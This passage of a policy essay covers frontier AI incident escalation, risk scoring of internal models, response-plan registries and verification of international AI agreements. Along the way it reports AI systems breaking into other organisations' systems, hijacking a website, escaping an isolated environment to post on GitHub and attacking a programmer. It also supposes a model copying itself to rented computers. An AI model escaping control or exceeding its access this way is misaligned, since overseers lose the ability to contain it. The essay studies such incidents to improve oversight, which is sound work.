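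Shared tiers would also make developers' forecasts much more useful to governments. Each company now estimates when it will pass its own next tier. If three companies instead expected to reach the same cyber tier in 10, 14 and 24 months, officials would know that a rule that takes 18 months to put in place would come too late for two of them. They could then start with a faster measure, such as a formal demand for stronger safeguards.

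## Criteria for escalating AI incidents

Developers' forecasts can help officials prepare, but officials also need rules for responding to incidents. Escalating an incident means passing it to people with more power to act, for example from a company to a government, or from one government to several. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers it too. Rules like these save time in a crisis only if they apply to the right events.

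### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They drew on the California law SB 53, the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, and emergency rules from fields such as health and finance. They narrowed 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order.

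The assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights (the files needed to run it); and a system that its developer may be unable to correct or shut down. For anything else, the assessor looks for related incidents, rates the harm from 1 to 5, and escalates at level 4 or above. The assessor also escalates a less harmful incident if containing it requires action abroad, or if it has done irreversible damage that affects other countries. A serious near miss that could recur elsewhere leads to an alert, which shares information without calling for a joint response.

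The team tried the procedure on ten real incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
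| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| The same campaign planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A platform for AI agents exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning of worse |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
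| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI not a cause |

The procedure worked best for single, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues did not measure whether different assessors would reach the same answers, and inconsistencies in their paper suggest that assessors might disagree. The detailed results put the psychological harm at level 4, but another passage puts it below level 4 in every category. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which criterion the spying and the Grok images met. These inconsistencies did not change the outcomes, but for harm confined to one country, the difference between level 3 and level 4 could decide whether anyone escalated it.

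The three discards are not clear successes either. The military case would have scored highest, and the team suggests referring such cases elsewhere instead of dropping them. It also considers a "hold for investigation" status for cases like the ricin plot, because confirmed help from AI would have led to immediate escalation.

### Missed threats and false alarms

A broader trigger misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed threats let harm build up unseen. The invented figures below assume that ten of 1,000 reports a year concern real threats, and that each false alarm costs $1 million and each missed threat $50 million.

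| Trigger | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed serious harm | 3 | 7 | 5 | $355 million |
| Confirmed serious harm, or an event on a short list | 8 | 2 | 40 | $140 million |
| Any harm or near miss | 10 | 0 | 400 | $400 million |

The middle rule is cheapest here. If a missed threat cost more than $180 million, the broadest rule would be cheaper, but only if officials investigated all 410 alarms. If they had time for only 100 and chose them at random, they would find two or three of the ten threats, no better than under the narrowest rule. A separate category for alerts eases the trade-off, because a mistaken alert costs less than a mistaken mobilisation.

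Nobody can yet fill in this table with real figures. Gomez and colleagues chose prominent or difficult incidents, so their test shows almost nothing about how many false alarms the criteria would raise in a year of ordinary reports.

### Rules that wait for confirmed harm

SB 53 mostly uses the narrowest kind of trigger. Under the definition in a California State Assembly analysis, theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. An earlier draft was broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. One remaining category requires no harm, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

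A company that discovers a theft may never learn what the thief did with the model. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its model's weights. The thief uses them in an attack that injures people on 1 May, and investigators trace the attack to the stolen model on 1 June. If the company has 15 days to report after the injury is confirmed, its report is due by 16 June. Starting the 15 days when the company discovers the theft would move the deadline to 16 March, three months earlier, when officials might still find the copy before it spreads.

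Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. International health rules offer a precedent, since they require countries to report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however mild the outbreak looks.

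California's rule missed several incidents in 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, and systems from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems in cases disclosed later. In August, OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November the state published its next steps on mandatory standards.

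Even the proposed list of immediate triggers needs more careful wording. The paper's summary includes any system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer", which describes the OpenAI models in July. But assessors must decide whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. OpenAI could do both once it noticed, so a strict assessor would find that the incident did not meet this test. The rule should also cover a system that acted outside its developer's control for a time, because the developer may not notice the next such system as quickly.

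### Harm that builds up across many incidents

At the peak in January, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, so an assessor who rated them one at a time would never escalate. SB 53 has the same weakness, because its test for catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident".

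Gomez and colleagues propose that assessors combine incidents with a shared cause and rate their total harm. The time allowed between incidents depends on the cause: about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for similar uses or victims, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. EU rules for banks already combine related computer failures over six months. The shorter windows failed in the Russian case because investigators connected some incidents months or years after they happened. Officials should be able to reopen a closed window when new evidence arrives.

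Some harms are continuous, so a rule that counts incidents would trigger escalation either permanently or never. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have had these problems anyway, and the figure alone does not show that ChatGPT caused any. The team recommends following banks' approach to fraud, which is to agree on a normal range of losses and escalate when losses fall outside it. For example, if the share of users rose to 0.10%, about 200,000 more people would show these risk factors, and officials would have a reason to investigate even if no single case stood out.

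A single company can spot a fault in its own model but not a pattern across several companies. To find such patterns, companies would need to measure the same thing in the same way, and at present each chooses its own categories. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. A national incident office would therefore also need reports from outside the industry.

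### Routing reports to people who can act

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes an early warning system for models that companies use internally, based on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The first of its two layers gets reports to people who can act on them. Company staff, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators send their findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity, checks for similar ones from other companies, and passes them to one of four groups of defenders, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has agreed in advance on its first steps, such as cutting a model's network access.

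The coordinator could notice patterns that no single company can see. If the same trick for getting past safeguards worked on models from two companies, the coordinator could warn the rest of the industry. Mehta suggests that two parts of the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, share the job, but neither can require such reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta describes internal models as among the least regulated, though California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are a useful start, but a three-month interval is slow for reporting that a model has escaped.

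### Scaling safeguards with a score

The second layer sets each model's safeguards, mainly through a score for how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a company's researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, because it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other systems:

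3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the coordinator takes the top of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The incomplete disclosure therefore raises the company's score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier.

The coordinator next checks how thoroughly people have tested the agent, giving less weight to each hour of testing if the testers work for the company or have limited access.

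| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for behaving safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate it further, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, add no new users or tools, and pay for more outside testing.

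Mehta calls the weights and thresholds illustrative, but the result depends heavily on them. If the highest plausible reach were 0.19 instead of 0.25, the agent would drop out of the strictest tier. If an hour of the company's own testing counted for 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would reach 1,008 and the agent would pass. Mehta's proposed standard tables for assigning autonomy and reach would make scores more consistent, but nobody has shown that models with higher scores do more harm. The formula also treats a model with ten times another's compute and a tenth of its reach as equally dangerous, without evidence that the two factors offset each other in that proportion.

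A less obvious problem is that autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders. If the most widely deployed model doubled its reach, the research agent's score would halve even if the agent itself hadn't changed. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, no score would rise. Yet Mehta wants to detect this kind of industry-wide build-up, and uses the scores as one input to an index of its speed. Two other inputs, dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, would help, but a fixed scale for autonomy and reach would be better.

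Multiplication also gives an isolated model a very low score, however capable it is. With full autonomy but a reach of 0.01, a model as large as the one in the example would score 3 × 10²⁴, far below the strictest tier. To address this, Mehta proposes a small minimum reach for highly capable models and rescoring models whenever their reach changes. But the minimum would have to be about 0.17 to put this model in the strictest tier, which is more than the 0.15 first assigned to an agent with 400 users.

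A new score also comes too late if nobody knows that the model's reach has changed. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model that escaped an isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED reported that the environment's only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. It would be safer to score a model by the reach it would have if isolation failed, and to relax its safeguards only after skilled outsiders had tried to break the isolation. The first layer does not depend on the score, so a government could set up a system for routing reports while researchers test better measures.

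### Exchanging planned responses

Even when a trigger works, the organisations involved may not know what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would prompt action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, then test the plans in exercises. Sensitive plans could be shared only with those who need them.

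Suppose a model has copied itself to rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut them down. The cloud provider plans to wait for a government order. The government plans to issue one once the developer has proved which computers are involved, but only the cloud provider has that proof. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the model running, a problem that an exercise would reveal in an afternoon.

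Mengesha draws on international health rules that set deadlines for reporting possible emergencies, the nuclear industry's common scale for describing accidents, and the United States' practice of assigning an agency to coordinate each sector of critical infrastructure. These regimes had decades to build trust, and countries still often lack the capacity to comply with the health rules. AI incidents are also harder to classify, since a cyberattack could disable a laboratory's safety systems and become a biological emergency.

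Companies might file impressive plans they do not intend to follow. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act, but a court would then have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and vague wording would again be a problem. Regular exercises would be a simpler first check, because if a company cannot find the person with authority to shut down a model during a drill, it is unlikely to do better in an emergency. Governments could base the first exercise on the Hugging Face break-in, asking each organisation what it would have done if the models had copied themselves to computers that OpenAI could not shut down.

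## Deciding when to develop tools for verifying an AI agreement

A government can order companies on its territory to take part in a drill, but it has no such power over a rival government. If two countries agree to limit dangerous AI work, each will want proof that the other is complying, because a country that holds back alone may fall behind and still face the danger. Most of the tools that could provide such proof do not exist yet, so governments have to decide whether to develop them before they know whether they will want an agreement.

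### The danger and the evader

Deciding when to develop verification tools calls for two threat models. The first covers the harm that would make states want an agreement, such as a loss of control over AI. It has to identify an activity that states could limit and show that one country's restraint would not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives an example of a possible rule that would require developers to test whether each frontier model can help with weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. If only one country followed the rule, its companies would lose time, and terrorists could still use a model from another country.

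The second model covers the state or company that might break the agreement. A company that breaks it has to hide the breach from its own government, which can search its offices and prosecute its managers. IFP thinks governments may already be able to enforce rules at home without new technology. A state can silence witnesses, keep inspectors away from a site and order several companies to help hide a breach, so Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to do this.

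They divide verification into four tasks, each of which deals with a general kind of evasion.

| Kind of evasion | What the other side needs to establish |
|---|---|
| A false account of how a model was made | Declared models and outputs came from the declared code and data |
| A declared model that breaks the rules | The model, its data and its code have the required properties |
| Undeclared work at a known data centre | Declared work accounts for all use of the site's chips |
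| Work at a hidden site, or spread over many small ones | No undeclared collection of chips is large enough to matter |

### From the evader's resources to a requirement

One way to define "large enough to matter" is by a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can express this threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and must also specify which chips to track. The harm model sets the threshold, and the evader's resources then determine how quickly the other side must notice a breach.

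Imagine an agreement that forbids any untested training run above 10²⁶ operations, and hidden chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time if better methods need only a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 3 days |

Searches every three months might find the 10,000-chip site in time, but a state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish training between searches. The last column shows that a requirement can become much stricter while engineers are still building the tools. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, plans for this by assuming that training methods may improve fast and that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues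 consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That scope exempts small users and would be cheaper to police, but rapid progress could make it too narrow.

The tools also need a low rate of false alarms. If inspectors check 200 data centres every month with a method that wrongly flags 1% of honest sites, they would make about 24 false accusations a year, which few agreements would survive. If the method catches a cheating site in half of its monthly checks, a site that cheats for six months has a 98% chance of being caught. If inspectors accused a site only when a second method, equally accurate and fully independent, also flagged it in the same month, false accusations would fall to about one every four years, and the chance of catching the cheating site would still be 82%.

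But if the two methods rely on the same records, one forgery can defeat both, much as one power failure can disable two reactor cooling systems. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several largely independent layers of verification. They also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, as nuclear rules do, so that inspectors would not always have to prove what happened inside a closed building.

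### What each method would check and expose

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Physical inspection is a further option. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no dates for the technical layers, but Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The build times below are rough estimates based on that view.

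| Method | What it would check | Readiness | Time to build | Information exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips a site has and how it is using them | Usable now | Months, mostly to agree access and train inspectors | Layout, equipment, perhaps other customers' work |
| Whistleblowing and staff interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Nearly usable; effectiveness unclear | Months | Whatever staff disclose |
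| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use; effectiveness unclear | Months to redirect, years for new sources | The target's secrets, and the spies' methods if they show their evidence |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Research designs | Two to five years | Little if the device works as intended, a great deal if someone tampers with it |
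| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the site's total | Unsolved technical problems | Two to five years | Power use, plus code and data when checkers rerun samples |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Basic versions common, strong ones unsolved | Five years or more if owners must replace chips | Potentially everything on the chip |

Inspection has the longest record, especially in the nuclear industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but nobody can yet do all three.

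A network tap could reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that records all data entering and leaving a data centre, turns it into hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the original data), and stamps each hash with the time. The other side sees the hashes but doesn't need to see the data at the time of recording. The data centre's owner later has to show that its declared work would have produced traffic with the same hashes. If some traffic has no match, the centre may have been doing undeclared work.

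Power meters allow something more like an audit. Analysts estimate from a site's electricity use how much computing it did, subtract the declared work and look for a remainder. They also rerun samples of the declared work to check that the declarations are true. But if analysts can estimate the total only to within 10%, a site that performs 10²⁶ operations could hide a run of 10²⁵, the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk, within the measurement error.

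Reruns require access to another party's model and data. Harack and colleagues propose doing them in a data centre that both sides have examined and that can run the checks without revealing the model or data. IFP instead describes an AI inspector that reads the sensitive material, reports only whether a breach occurred, and then wipes its memory. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would be hard when developers cannot yet be sure how their own models will behave.

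None of these devices can find an undeclared data centre. That task falls mainly to intelligence agencies, and IFP wants American agencies to track large stocks of foreign chips much as they track nuclear material. An agreement that covers known sites well could still fail if nobody funds the search for undeclared ones.

### A lead-time calculation

Suppose the tools take four years, including testing, installation and acceptance by the other side. Suppose also that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between three and eight years from now. If research starts today, there is an 80% chance that the tools will be ready in time. Each year of delay lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. If officials wait until the danger is established, say one year before it arrives, the tools will always be three years late.

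An interim method changes the decision about when to develop verification tools. For example, if inspectors could be ready within a year but would have to enter data centres often and see much more than either side would like, the decision would depend on whether states would accept such visits.

| When research starts | Chance the tools are in time | Chance of some workable method, if states have a 30% chance of accepting inspections | The same, if they have a 90% chance |
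|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 86% | 98% |
| In two years | 40% | 58% | 94% |
| One year before the danger | 0% | 30% | 90% |

If states would almost certainly accept intrusive inspections, early research mainly shortens the time they have to tolerate them. If states would probably refuse, early research largely determines whether an agreement can be verified at all. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Rivals that also use those data centres for intelligence work are unlikely to welcome either, so the 30% column seems more realistic than the 90% one.

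Real forecasts resemble the example. According to IFP, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, while METR, using a simple model, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If developing the tools took four years from January 2027, they would be ready in January 2031, at least two years after the company leaders' date and about a year before METR's.

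Even a rough first threat model can justify the research. Suppose the work costs $400 million, there is a one-in-ten chance that states will want an agreement, and they cannot reach one without the tools. If the research has an 80% chance of finishing in time, it has an 8% chance of making an agreement possible. It pays for itself if that agreement would prevent at least $5 billion of harm. Righetti's central estimate of the extra harm from AI-assisted biological attacks was about $100 billion a year. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, an agreement that halved the harm for a single year would justify the cost.

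### Who might pay for the research

So far, hardly anyone has worked on tools for verifying an AI agreement. IFP found in August that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification, and that no organisation had a mandate to make sure the tools would be ready when needed. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton counts only about 15 full-time engineers and estimates that total spending on tools for international agreements has been below £15 million.

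tomsmilton wants the British government to start a verification team in the AI Security Institute. The team would begin by reviewing existing pilot projects and trying to disguise one kind of AI work as another. It would then make grants and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. A £10 million project, on this account, would put Britain in the lead. The author runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification tools, and openly declares the interest, so ministers should get the estimates checked. The forecast that every AI data centre may one day contain such equipment is especially convenient for a company that hopes to sell it.

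But there is a case for government involvement even if that forecast is wrong, because testing these tools properly requires attackers as skilled as a hostile state's, and few people outside national security agencies have that experience. Britain also set a useful precedent around 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes a similar role for Australia.

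IFP proposes a larger plan, in which an American consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry would set targets, make grants and share hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. A £10 million British project would therefore have to borrow equipment or work on a small part of the problem.

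The consortium would also offer prizes for solving well-defined problems and run a contest in which teams with small computing clusters sign mock agreements. Teams would win money for cheating undetected or for catching others. A pilot data centre would test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. IFP also wants two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to fund programmes. It cites Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

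The contest is the most valuable of these ideas because it would measure how often cheats succeed. Without such figures, a government cannot tell whether a tool meets the requirement it set by modelling the evader.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. In September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week the two countries had agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to *China and the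 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

President Trump remained wary of going further. Days after the September summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

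Trump and Xi did agree that a human should always take part in a decision to launch a major military operation, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These steps compare awkwardly with Harack and colleagues' estimates of what states can verify.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? | Closest US–Chinese step |
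|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition | Plan to exchange testing methods |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe | Incident channel |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes | None announced |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited | Pledge on human involvement |

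The military pledge is in the area where verification is hardest, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work. The incident channel is easier to set up, but neither side could easily tell if the other had kept quiet about an incident. According to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026), public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The announcements do not include rules on data centres, where research would help most.

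Chip policy may also make verification harder. In November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. If China relied more on its own chips, security features in American chips would not cover them, and American sales records would show less and less of China's computing power.

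Each country would also want to examine any device the other had designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses how the two countries could do research that both trust. This work could begin without a treaty, and it would shorten the slowest part of the lead time if getting a tool accepted takes longer than building it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

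### Reasons to hold back

Harack and colleagues argue that better verification makes new agreements possible. For example, new ways to check missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude a 1987 treaty banning a whole class of missiles. A crisis can make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Baker and colleagues think research now will determine whether states have tested equipment at that point or only a few early designs. IFP adds that if states cannot check compliance with narrow limits, they may have to choose between a complete stop and no agreement.

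Many different rules for an AI agreement would need the same basic evidence of which models, data and code a site used. Research on collecting that evidence is therefore unlikely to go to waste, even if nobody knows yet what the rules would be. But building thousands of devices to enforce one particular threshold would be premature. Baker and colleagues concede that it is hard to find technical rules that achieve a policy's aim, and the dispute over pretraining loss shows how easily a simple measure can miss progress made another way.

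The danger to secrets is more serious. A tap in a working data centre could expose valuable models or military work, and anyone who controlled it might gain power over the site. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of the tools for enforcement. Researchers can avoid most of this risk while developing the tools by using test clusters that hold no secrets. Their work will still produce knowledge about how to cheat, so they should share details of unfixed weaknesses only with people who need them.

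False confidence could do the most harm, because it would affect how a government treats its rival. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the other side is cheating, and their tools catch 90% of cheating at known sites. After a year without an alarm, they might lower their estimate to about 2%. But an evader who understood the tools would use a hidden site, where the chance of detection might be only 10%. In that case, the same year without an alarm should lower the estimate only to about 18%.

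More research can reduce this error if it includes honest tests against skilled attackers. Governments could fund prototypes and contests now, and wait to install the tools in working data centres until an agreement looks possible. Before signing one, ministers should ask for separate detection rates for known and hidden sites, because an average would depend on where officials expected the other side to cheat.

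## Gathering information before making rules

Building verification tools now and installing them later is an example of a strategy that *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends for most AI regulation. Governments would quickly build the information channels, expertise and legal powers they may need, but hold back most rules on what developers can do until the need for them is clear.

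### The case for radical optionality

The argument has four premises. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

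Recent experience supports the fourth premise more than the others. The EU's AI Office had a year to prepare for enforcement but began it with a team of only 38.

Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, such as test results, to a government agency in confidence. Auditors would later check that these policies were adequate and that companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warned officials about serious risks. Governments would test models themselves, subsidise independent testers and write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft. They would also hire more specialists than their current duties require and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it had decided what federal rules should replace them.

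Any rules that pass should be easy to update. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

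The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think the stakes are so high that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open.

### When waiting costs more than acting

An invented example shows how valuable such preparation could be. A harm of 100 has a 10% chance of happening, and a rule that costs 8 would prevent it completely. Without the rule the expected loss is 10, so adopting it now is better than never adopting it. But there is a 90% chance that the rule is unnecessary. If officials could first find out whether the danger was real, they would adopt the rule only when it was needed, and its average cost would fall to 0.8.

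That assumes that waiting does no damage. If the danger is real and a share x of the harm occurs during the wait, waiting costs:

0.1 × (8 + 100x) = 0.8 + 10x

Waiting is therefore worse than acting now once x exceeds 0.72. If the danger has probability p, this threshold is (8 ÷ harm) × (1 − p) ÷ p, so it falls quickly as the danger becomes more likely or more severe.

| Chance that the danger is real | Harm | Waiting is worse if more than this share occurs during the wait |
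|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 72% |
| 30% | 100 | 19% |
| 50% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7% |

People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree about the method and differ only on p or x.

The example leaves out that research costs money and can give the wrong answer. If a study costs 1 and misses a real danger three times in ten, the limit in the first row falls from 72% to 49%. The example also leaves out that rules are hard to repeal, may block useful inventions, and often burden different people from those they protect.

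More importantly, the officials in the example already know a remedy that works. Suppose instead that they have two possible rules, each costing 8, and cannot tell which would work. Choosing one now costs 8 plus an expected loss of 5, or 13 in total, which is worse than doing nothing. The second premise describes this situation, which is the best reason for holding back detailed rules.

Nor does the wait end when officials learn the truth. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over five years and learning takes one year. If officials then need three more years to pass a law and hire staff, x is 0.8 and waiting costs 8.8. If they already have the staff and the legal powers and can act within six months, x is 0.3 and waiting costs 3.8. (A rule adopted today would also take time to work, which the original comparison ignores.)

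Preparation is therefore worth up to 5 in this example, more than half the cost of the rule. An almost unlimited budget for preparation makes sense only if the stakes are far larger, and even then governments might do more good by spending some of the money on defences such as DNA synthesis screening.

### Will the evidence arrive?

Waiting is worthwhile in the example only because officials learn something in the meantime. A central question in a dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is whether they would do so in practice.

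Several prominent people have argued for waiting. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI are meaningless, since there are no past data to check them against. In a 2024 article, seventeen academics wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments.

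In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all of these and reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court may later see the documents. A government that waits for evidence can therefore wait for years without learning about dangers that nobody recorded.

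Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen academics had ties to AI companies that their article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the academics' argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues usefully separate rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a rule of the first kind, and a required nutrition label is one of the second. If an ingredient is poorly understood, that can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but it is also a reason to require the label sooner. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of the second kind, including registration of models, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the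 EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

*Radical Optionality* recommends many of the measures on this list, and the seventeen academics had also called for incident reporting and a registry. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should require such measures or only encourage them.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science" and asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts as evidence not only harm that has already happened but also simulations, tests designed to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries. Some harms can be predicted without being observed, as when people predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous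 damage without watching one explode.

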